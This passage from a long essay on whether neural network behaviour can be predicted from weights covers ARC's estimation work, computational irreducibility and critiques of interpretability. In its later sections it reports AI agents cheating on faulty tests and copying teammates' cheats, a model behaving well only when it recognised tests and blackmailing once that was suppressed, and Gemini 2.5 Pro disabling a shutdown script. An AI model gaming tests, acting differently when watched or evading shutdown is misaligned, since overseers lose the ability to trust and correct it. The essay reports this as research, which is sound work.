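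Methods based on internals have done less well on language models. Hilton describes an earlier study of small transformers with one to four layers. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to roughly 100,000 runs.

The best method based on internals split the activations just before the output into two parts that it assumed were independent. Each first part could then be paired with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations. The method did better than simple sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts 1/1,000 as much.

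Importance sampling counts as a black-box method because it works by running the network. But Hilton admits that the distinction isn't sharp. The winning versions used gradients, which depend on the weights, to find inputs that make the event more likely. The losing method analyzed only the last step of the model, not the mechanism in the earlier layers.

### A public contest

In 2026 ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants had to estimate the average output of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget, using any method they liked. In its announcement, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

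The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide with eight hidden layers, and the first main phase raised the depth to 32. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. The second phase closed to entries on October 17.

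Many of the published entries improved on random sampling by spacing their inputs more evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one that ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs. This entry scored 4.2 times better than random sampling, although it chose the inputs without using any information about the network.

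Mechanistic methods also improved during the contest. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey by another participant, reports a method that cut the squared error by 77 percent compared with third-order cumulant propagation. The method's squared error was still about eight times that of running the network on an evenly spaced set of inputs. The same team also combined the two approaches, using an analytical estimate of the ninth layer to correct an average from actual runs, which reduced the error by about 18 percent. The survey covers only published methods, and many high-scoring entrants did not publish theirs.

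These results don't refute ARC's conjecture that a good enough mechanistic method exists, because researchers may not have found it yet. But for random networks 32 layers deep, running the network was still the best way to learn its average output.

### From random networks to trained ones

Training starts from random weights, and ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and a method that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. An explanation would have to specify which high-order cumulants to add.

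Nobody knows how to calculate a network's behavior from its weights in general without running it. ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. But Winer writes that the researchers do not fully understand a single nontrivial problem in which they have to find structure and use it in an estimate. Winer says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign for the research program.

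The principle is also bold. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without playing any games, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts on obstacles to the program, though Winer says they appeared before much of what ARC now considers central to it.

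Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a network's finished weights are always enough to predict its behavior without running it. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that it still works but no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them would be no more useful than running the network. Ordinary training may never produce such weights, but a method for catching deceptive models has to allow for them.

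ARC proposes solving this by watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a training procedure that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. The finished weights contain no short explanation of the high average, because it arose by chance. But anyone who watched the search would know that the procedure had selected for it.

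In ARC's version of the principle for trained networks, finding the explanation may take about as long as the training. ARC would consider even a doubled training cost well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The plan assumes that someone can recognize structure as it forms, but Winer says nobody has solved this problem for even a simple case.

The eventual aim is to train networks directly on mechanistic estimates. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, so the network may never learn to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate could include the disaster's probability from the start. Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the lower efficiency may arise because errors from random samples differ at each step and partly cancel, while a mechanistic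 estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time.

### Inputs without a formula

Cumulant propagation starts from a formula for the input distribution, and no such formula exists for what people type into a chatbot. Winer accepts that researchers have to learn about real inputs by sampling them. The ban on trusting samples exists because training might have shaped a model to look good on tests, a concern that doesn't apply to the questions people ask. Researchers could therefore use samples to describe the inputs and then calculate from the weights what the network does with them.

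For example, suppose a network fails whenever a certain quantity is above 3, and we know that the quantity is Gaussian with variance 1 but do not know its mean. We observe 100 values that average 0. Probably none of them is above 3, so counting failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero. The Gaussian formula with mean 0 gives 0.135 percent. Since the average of 100 values has a standard error of 0.1, the true mean could easily be 0.1 higher or lower, which would make the failure rate 0.19 or 0.10 percent.

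This works only if the quantity is Gaussian far from its mean, and 100 values near the mean are weak evidence of that. With real text, most of the difficulty would be in choosing a description of the inputs that is accurate for the rare ones. ARC has spent little time on this problem so far.

### Estimates compared with proofs

A mechanistic estimate comes with no guarantee for any particular network. Some researchers have instead used knowledge of a mechanism to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. This takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs for a network that reads four integers from 0 to 63. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this to be feasible.

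Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs of how well a model performs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list, then tried 102 proof strategies that relied on the mechanism to different degrees. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on performance. We can therefore use a proof's length and the tightness of its bound to measure how much of the mechanism an explanation captures.

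*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation led to a proof of at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful bound on accuracy, even though they described real parts of the mechanism.

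Gross and colleagues found that the main difficulty was the small, apparently random deviations of the real weights from the idealized mechanism. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. If 100 deviations can each change an output by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total change of 1. An estimate based on the assumption that the deviations are independent gives a typical total of only √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, because they mostly cancel. Over many layers, the worst-case allowance can grow until the bound is useless, while the estimate may still be accurate. But if the deviations are related in a way that nobody has noticed, the estimate will be wrong, though the proof will still hold.

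## Is a network's behavior computationally irreducible?

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can get its result with much less work than running it step by step. If trained networks were irreducible, someone who understood their mechanisms would still have to run them to learn what they do.

A chaotic process need not be irreducible, as the shortcut formula for the logistic map shows. Irreducibility also differs from randomness. An irreducible process can follow a deterministic rule from an exactly known starting state, but finding its millionth state still takes about a million steps.

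### Two cellular automata

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who named the property, illustrates it with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells with a rule for producing the next row. In the simplest kind, a cell's new color depends only on its old color and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, and Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Let black be 1 and white be 0. Rule 90 is

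new cell = (left + right) mod 2,

so a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbors was black. Starting from one black cell, the rule draws Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Odd numbers are black and even numbers are white. If we count rows and places from zero, the number at place k of row t is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), so the color is C(t, k) mod 2.

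The coefficient C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1. For example, 10 is 1010 in binary and 2 is 0010, so C(10, 2) is odd (it is 45). C(10, 3) is even (it is 120) because 3 is 0011, which has a 1 in the last position, where 10 has a 0. To find the value of a cell in row one million, we only have to compare two numbers of at most 20 binary digits.

Rule 30 looks almost as simple:

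new cell = (left + max(center, right)) mod 2.

Starting from one black cell, Rule 30's center column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and never seems to settle into a pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) reports that 500,025,038 of the column's first billion cells are black. He offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column. One is whether finding the nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Running the rule to that cell takes about n² cell updates.

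The question was still open in September 2026, according to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026). *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that any finite machine that reads the binary digits of n, starting with the last, and outputs the nth center cell would need at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out some very simple shortcuts, but a more complicated one could still exist.

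People sometimes find a shortcut for a computation after a long time without one. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe found a way in 1995, though the work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proved a formula for rule 22, which turns a cell black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black. The formula gives 128 black cells in row one million.

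Mathematicians can also prove facts about rule 30 without a shortcut for computing single cells. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that no starting row with a finite number of black cells, except the all-white row, produces a center column that stays white forever. Under rule 90, some of these other rows do produce one. Nobody could have proved the rule 30 result by running the rule, because there are infinitely many starting rows.

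### A trained network with a shortcut

The small networks that learn modular addition have a shortcut too. For a network that adds on a clock face with 113 hours, Nanda and colleagues found that the score of each possible answer c is approximately

Σ Aₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the inputs, the sum covers a few frequencies k, and the weights determine the positive numbers Aₖ. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer, so that answer gets the highest score. For 70 and 60, it is 130 − 113 = 17. A forward pass takes more than a hundred thousand multiplications to get the same result.

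Anyone who knew the training task could have guessed that the network would output 17. Knowing the mechanism also gives us a reason to expect correct answers for pairs that nobody has tried. The weights looked like a disordered list of numbers until researchers analyzed them, so a complicated appearance is weak evidence that a network is irreducible.

### Wolfram's argument about training

Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that such tidy mechanisms are exceptions. He thinks even simple programs commonly produce irreducible behavior. Training makes many small changes to a network and keeps those that improve its results, whether or not anyone could understand them, so he concludes that it will usually arrive at an irreducible process that happens to work. He compares this to building a wall from stones found lying around, where only the shapes of the stones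 explain the wall's pattern.

Wolfram's evidence comes from very simple models of learning. One is a grid in which each cell follows either rule 4 or rule 146, and each cell's choice of rule acts like a weight. The training procedure switches one cell's rule at random and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. Wolfram used this to find grids in which a pattern starting from one black cell dies out after exactly 50 steps. Different random changes led to different solutions, most of them complicated. A person can design a simple solution by putting a single rule 146 cell in the right place, but the training procedure normally didn't find it.

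Wolfram concludes that people can explain trained networks only in "pockets" of reducibility, the aspects of a system that they can work out with limited effort. For example, a gas flows in a regular way even though the motions of its molecules are extremely complicated. He also argues that designers who want to guarantee what a system will do have to make it reducible, which prevents it from using the full power of computation.

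The grids show that training can succeed without producing a mechanism that people recognize. Wolfram inferred their irreducibility from their complicated appearance and his experience with other simple programs, but he did not prove that they have no shortcuts.

Training also favored general mechanisms less strongly in the grids than it does in real networks. In one experiment, Wolfram trained a grid to compute a function from the position of a single black cell, and the training inputs included every possible position, so the grid never had to handle a new one. A language model constantly gets new inputs, and a mechanism that captures a regularity will work on more of them than a collection of coincidences will. In the modular addition networks, training first produced memorized answers and later replaced them with a general method.

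However, researchers chose modular addition and bracket counting partly because they looked simple. Wolfram could call each success a pocket of reducibility, and no number of them would refute his theory, because it allows for such pockets everywhere. The theory is informative only if it identifies which behavior lies outside the pockets. Wolfram leaves open whether the pockets in machine learning will include the things people care about.

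### Predictions that leave out the detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such pockets in cellular automata. They replaced each block of N neighboring cells with a single larger cell and looked at the pattern only at intervals. Let F be one step of the original rule, P the replacement of blocks, and G a rule for the larger cells. If the interval is also N steps, the simplification works when

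P(Fᴺ(x)) = G(P(x))

for every row x. A forecaster can then simplify the row first and run G, which has N times fewer cells and N times fewer steps.

Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's grids, is an example we can check by hand. It turns a cell black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. Its patterns often look random. We can divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black.

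Under this rule, three neighboring black cells can come only from five black cells in the row before. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. After three steps, a block is therefore black exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were black at the start. A stretch of 101 black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps, so we can predict that it will disappear after 153 steps. But this doesn't let us predict how the cells in the other blocks are arranged, and most of the random-looking pattern is in those blocks.

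Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for rules in all of Wolfram's classes, including the complex ones. *Prediction* (2010) reports that rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation, becomes relatively simple and predictable at a coarser level. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues more generally that irreducibility rules out only prediction by the strictest standards.

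A forecaster may not know in advance which details to leave out. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then had it continue new patterns from their first half. The network was usually right where the pattern was simple, but only roughly right where it was complicated. This experiment doesn't show that the complicated parts lacked regularity, since another method might have found more.

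For neural networks, one way to leave out detail is to average over inputs. ARC's method for random networks calculates an average output with less computation than sampling, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to find the output on any one input.

### The case for simply running the model

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, uses irreducibility to argue against relying on interpretability for AI safety. Its author, Peter, argues as follows:

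1. Biological systems, such as ecosystems, are often irreducible.
2. Large neural networks interacting with their surroundings resemble biological systems.
3. The most efficient way to predict such a network is therefore to run it in the exact environment where people will use it.
4. Simplified models can make reliable predictions about new environments, but only limited ones, and these models usually come from studying behavior.

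Peter concludes that studying the fine details of a network is unlikely to give reliable forecasts of advanced AI in the time available.

The claim about ecosystems comes from the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues. They argue that species interact in too many ways, and create too many new conditions for one another, for any simplified model to predict an ecosystem's future state. This is plausible, but failing to find a good model doesn't prove that none exists. They also write that the mix of species in a forest can be roughly predictable even when nobody can tell which species will fill a particular gap.

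In the comments, Beth objected that the argument would also apply to humans, who are biological systems too, yet we can make many useful predictions about them from their goals, habits and knowledge. Peter agreed and said the main point was that it is hard to identify a person's intentions from their brain. That difficulty may be serious, but unlike irreducibility, it could be reduced with better tools.

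Other replies question how closely networks resemble biological systems. Beren points out that researchers know a network's wiring, learning algorithm and training data, can read every activation, and can repeat experiments on identical copies. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to brains. Peter argued in the post that better access would speed progress only moderately, and cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain that fell far short of its goal. Beren and Esben reply that poor management may explain the failure and that one project is weak evidence about a whole field.

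The comparison with ecosystems is also weaker because networks can be copied. A developer can run an exact copy of a network before releasing it, whereas nobody can copy a lake to see what a new species of fish would do to it. Even an irreducible network is therefore predictable on any input the developer already has. This supports Peter's advice to test models, but it doesn't help with inputs that nobody has thought of. Some tests are also hard to arrange because, as Erik notes, testing whether a model would turn against its developers means giving it a real opportunity or fooling it with a fake one.

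Erik mainly objects to the idea that running a model is the only efficient way to predict its behavior. Anyone who knows roughly how DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict all its moves without running it. AlphaZero's past results support the same prediction, so this example doesn't show that studying a network's internals is the best way to predict its behavior. Erik's stronger example is an imaginary chess network that nobody has run. If researchers found that it searches through possible moves and gives high values to winning positions, they could predict before its first game that it would play well.

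Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether a model is in a test environment, and see that changing its result makes the model behave very differently. They would have learned something important without predicting any particular answer. Erik calls this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but irreducibility doesn't rule it out. Another commenter thinks such examples are too favorable because harm could arise from long chains of interactions that aren't visible in the network's internals, since they take place between an AI and the world.

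Peter replied to Esben that deceptive intent is probably a fine-grained property, about as hard to find in a network as the genes for a behavior are to find in a genome. Biologists learned by studying behavior, not genes, that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than a drive to have as many descendants as possible. But the two drives would have been hard to tell apart before effective birth control, because they would have led to much the same behavior, just as the two rules for parentheses agreed on every familiar string.

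Another objection is that irreducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Some sciences, such as chemistry, predict new situations well, while others, such as ecology, do so poorly. The prize question about rule 30 is a strict yes-or-no test. It concerns only how fast the work grows with n, so a method that always saved 90 percent of the work would not count as a shortcut. That saving would still be very useful to a developer who spends months testing a model.

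### What mathematicians have proved

A single forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers and takes a fixed amount of computation for a text of a given length, so anyone with the weights can find the output and know in advance how much computation it will take.

Checking a property over all possible inputs is much harder. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-hard for networks with ReLUs. A fast method that worked in every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

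A small construction shows the connection. Suppose a puzzle asks us to make each of n statements true or false so that m conditions hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". We can build a network with n inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For this condition, the network computes

s = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. To rule out inputs between true and false, it also computes a penalty for each input,

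x − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The output is the sum of the m values of s minus all the penalties. It can never be more than m, and it equals m exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Anyone who can tell whether the output ever reaches m can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

With 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. Someone who tests a network one input at a time would have to try them all, so the large number doesn't support the claim that running a network is the best way to learn what it does.

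Finding an explanation may also be hard. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering* treats questions about a network's internals as mathematical problems and challenges the common intuition that full access to the network makes these questions easy to answer.

Generation can go on indefinitely, which leads to a stronger limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write another that runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a large language model connected to an unlimited external memory can carry out any program. Therefore, no method can determine, for every such system and every prompt, whether the system will ever write a particular word.

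Real systems have limited memory, and operators usually limit the number of tokens a model generates. To find out whether a model will write a particular word within the next 10,000 tokens, someone could run an exact copy for that many tokens with the same inputs and random seed. Because memory is finite, someone could in principle compute the answers even to questions about endless generation, though it might take far longer than anyone could wait.

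Some computations also have no large shortcut. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems can be solved in a given time but not in much less. If a network solves such a problem, predicting its answers is as hard as solving the problem. Suppose someone asks a model that can run code for the color of the millionth cell in rule 30's center column. Predicting the answer with certainty seems to require computing the cell, but we can easily predict that the model will write a short program and answer either black or white.

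These theorems don't show how hard it is to predict a typical trained network. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists assume, then no method is fast on every network, but many individual cases can still be easy. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve such problems with hundreds of thousands of conditions, because the problems have a structure that software can exploit. Similarly, Turing's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program stops.

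Training could make networks easier to analyze than the worst case, because solutions with regular structure tend to work on new inputs. But ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being easy to analyze, so this isn't guaranteed.

### Predicting an agent smarter than the forecaster

Another argument relies on intelligence instead of computing time. If a weak chess player could predict every move a strong program would make, the player could make the same moves and play as well as the program. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all the program's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses similar reasoning in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) to argue that people cannot accurately and consistently predict all the actions of a superintelligent AI.

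The argument applies to forecasters who rely on their own ability. A weak player with a copy of the chess program can predict its moves by running it. This is consistent with the argument, because the player and the copy together play as well as the program.

The argument also doesn't rule out less complete predictions. Yudkowsky stresses that someone can be unsure what an agent will do but confident about the result. For example, a person who could never prove a difficult theorem may correctly predict that a capable model will produce a proof that passes a computer check.

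Such forecasts require knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. A chess program's designers built it to win, so we can predict the kind of position it will reach without knowing the moves. Developers of language models specify goals less precisely, and training may produce tendencies other than the ones they wanted. If we know that an agent is very capable but not what it will pursue, we can't predict even the general outcome. In that case, evidence from the network's internals about its goals would be more useful than a forecast of its next action.

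### Behavior that depends on other agents

A model's weights also do not contain the surroundings in which people will use it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much surroundings can matter when AI agents work together. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

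When agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents based on the same model worked in teams and could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A developer who tested only single agents would have badly underestimated the problem.

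Small changes to the text had large effects. In one experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

The same file had different effects on different models, so the surroundings alone did not determine the behavior. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9 percent cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat, 86 percent when it contained one, and 94 percent when it contained three.

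Groups of agents are harder to forecast because one agent's output becomes another's input. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for those without one. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so measurements from the first problem would have predicted the second poorly.

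These results do not show that the agents are irreducible. The agents read their teammates' work as text, so anyone with the same text, weights and random seeds could repeat every run. Their behavior is hard to predict because we don't know in advance what they will read, and there are too many possible team histories to test them all.

Knowing the mechanism could help developers choose which histories to test. Vaid trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect statements that cheating was allowed. The scores were scaled so that the average was 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent told that it could cheat. Agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a probe doesn't show what causes the cheating. If further experiments showed that this signal causes cheating,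 developers could look for other messages that raise the signal before their agents encounter them in use.

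## Can an explanation short enough to read cover the rare cases?

Many interpretability researchers have hoped to examine a finished model and find its dangerous tendencies, including ones that no test has triggered. Critics reply that any explanation a person can read is too short to include the unusual cases in which the model behaves dangerously. Two leading research teams have since lowered their ambitions, though mostly for other reasons.

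### Amodei's brain scan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the optimists' case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. His long-run aim was a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that a reliable scan for even very advanced models would exist within five to ten years, but worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first.

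Amodei gave several reasons why testing a model's behavior is not enough. Questioning a model to detect deception is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. There are also a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and testers can discover one only by trying it. Amodei thought that researchers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could see inside the model. Training might also teach a model to seem well-behaved, so developers need a check that is independent of the training.

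Amodei's scan has a more modest aim than the work of Sharkey and colleagues, who hope to predict behavior on arbitrary inputs. The scan could detect a tendency to deceive without predicting when the model would act on it. Blocking every jailbreak, however, would require knowing how the model responds to prompts that nobody has thought of.

### The compression argument

A month later, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this project was likely to fail. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reasoned, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

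An explanation short enough to read can describe the main patterns but has to leave out most exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in these cases. An explanation that omits them would therefore be least useful for predicting the behavior that matters most for safety.

File size somewhat overstates the problem, because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. But there is evidence that current methods do lose a lot. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a short list of features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that using the rebuilt activations at one point in a language model usually makes it as bad at predicting the next token as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing.

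The usual scores also reveal little about rare cases. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct next token. Suppose that an explanation matches the model perfectly except on one token in 10,000, where it makes p about 22,000 times too small. Since ln 22,000 is about 10, the average loss rises by only

10 / 10,000 = 0.001.

An explanation could therefore have an excellent score and still be badly wrong about the few requests that matter.

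### Rare inputs with simple causes

The argument is strongest against explanations meant to cover everything a model does. Developers often ask a narrower question, such as whether a model will sabotage code, and the answer may be short even if the model is very large. The bracket circuit, for example, takes a few sentences to describe, and it correctly predicted failures on unusually long lists.

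A rare event can also have a simple cause. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain password might do so once in a billion requests, but one sentence is enough to describe the problem. A short explanation fails when there are many unrelated exceptions. Suppose that a million different quirks can each make a model fail, and that the kth most common quirk causes 1/k as many failures as the most common one. An explanation that lists the top 1,000 covers

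(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 7.5/14.4,

or 52 percent of failures. The other 999,000 quirks cause the rest.

Whether a short explanation can cover the rare, dangerous cases depends largely on whether they share a cause. If a model has a hidden goal, that goal could explain many kinds of harmful behavior, and a scan might find it. Jailbreaks could be harder because they may work for many different reasons, though they may still have a step in common. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the example of a claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If the claim is right, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. But someone who has found the direction still doesn't know which prompts will suppress it.

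An explanation can also be useful even if it is too long for a person to read. ARC's mechanistic estimates, for example, would not need a human reader. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. At ten words each, their descriptions would take someone about ten years of full-time work to read, but a computer could search them for features related to deception. The search could miss some of these features, though, because the descriptions may leave out what a feature does in unusual contexts.

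### What the comparison with weather supports

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should start with large-scale patterns and work from the top down, as researchers do with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain behavior neuron by neuron.

Physics-based weather forecasts are mechanistic even though they ignore individual molecules. The software divides the atmosphere into cells, describes each by averages such as temperature, pressure and wind, and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how these change. Those laws should also hold in a storm unlike any on record.

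The averages are reliable because they cover so many molecules. A cubic meter of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, and the random variation in an average of N independent quantities is about 1/√N of the variation in one of them. For that much air, the fraction is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, far too small to measure. Nobody has found averages in a neural network that follow such dependable laws. A network's behavior can also depend heavily on a few parts, like the twelve in the quotation-mark circuit, which an average over all the parts could easily miss.

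The comparison is therefore a good argument for finding the right level of detail, but it gives little reason to give up on mechanisms. The success of weather models that learn from past data supports the critics better, but AI developers have no comparable record of rare failures to learn from.

### Do top-down methods do better on rare cases?

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down method called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They say they have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

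One argument for this approach is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, so studying individual parts may not reveal much. But behavior can seem stable only because the test inputs are familiar, as happened when researchers removed attention patterns in the parentheses experiment.

A pattern of activity, or direction, is also a highly compressed description. In a model that represents each token with 5,000 numbers, a direction is a list of 5,000 numbers, usually fitted to ordinary examples. If compression loses edge cases, there is no obvious reason to expect a direction to keep them.

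In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could do badly on a standard test of it and still reveal it in response to an unusual prompt.

The best evidence for simple top-down methods comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved in 0 percent of the tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognizing them. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how researchers countered this by taking the difference between the model's activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracting it while the model ran. The rate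 of misbehavior then rose to about 8 percent, according to Google DeepMind's team.

The intervention showed that the clean test results were misleading, but researchers still had to run the tests, and the 8 percent applies only to the scenarios they tried. The result also depends on which direction they subtract. Subtracting some other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone. Researchers also can't easily rule out that subtracting a direction causes misbehavior as a side effect. So far, there is little evidence that top-down methods predict rare cases better than detailed mechanisms do.

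### Why two laboratories changed their plans

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would provide a readable description of any activation. At first the team measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. Nanda, who leads the team, says he learned little from this in the first half of the year, and the team started testing the autoencoders on practical tasks.

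One of these tests bears directly on forecasting. The team predicted that a classifier using a few readable features would handle new kinds of input better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. The features also did poorly at making models unlearn things. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The features were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a particular person. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

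By December the team had also stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. Google DeepMind's team listed several obstacles:

- Networks store overlapping concepts in the same neurons, sometimes across several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders still make large errors, with no sign that these will disappear.
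- When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret.
- Modern models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single forward pass explains less of what they do.

The team did not rule out that more time and money could overcome these problems, but it now chooses tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Without examining its activations, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down came first, the model always complied.

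This method depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters, which they may do less as they improve. Lindsey (2026) explained on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that this concern is one reason Anthropic's team changed its priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

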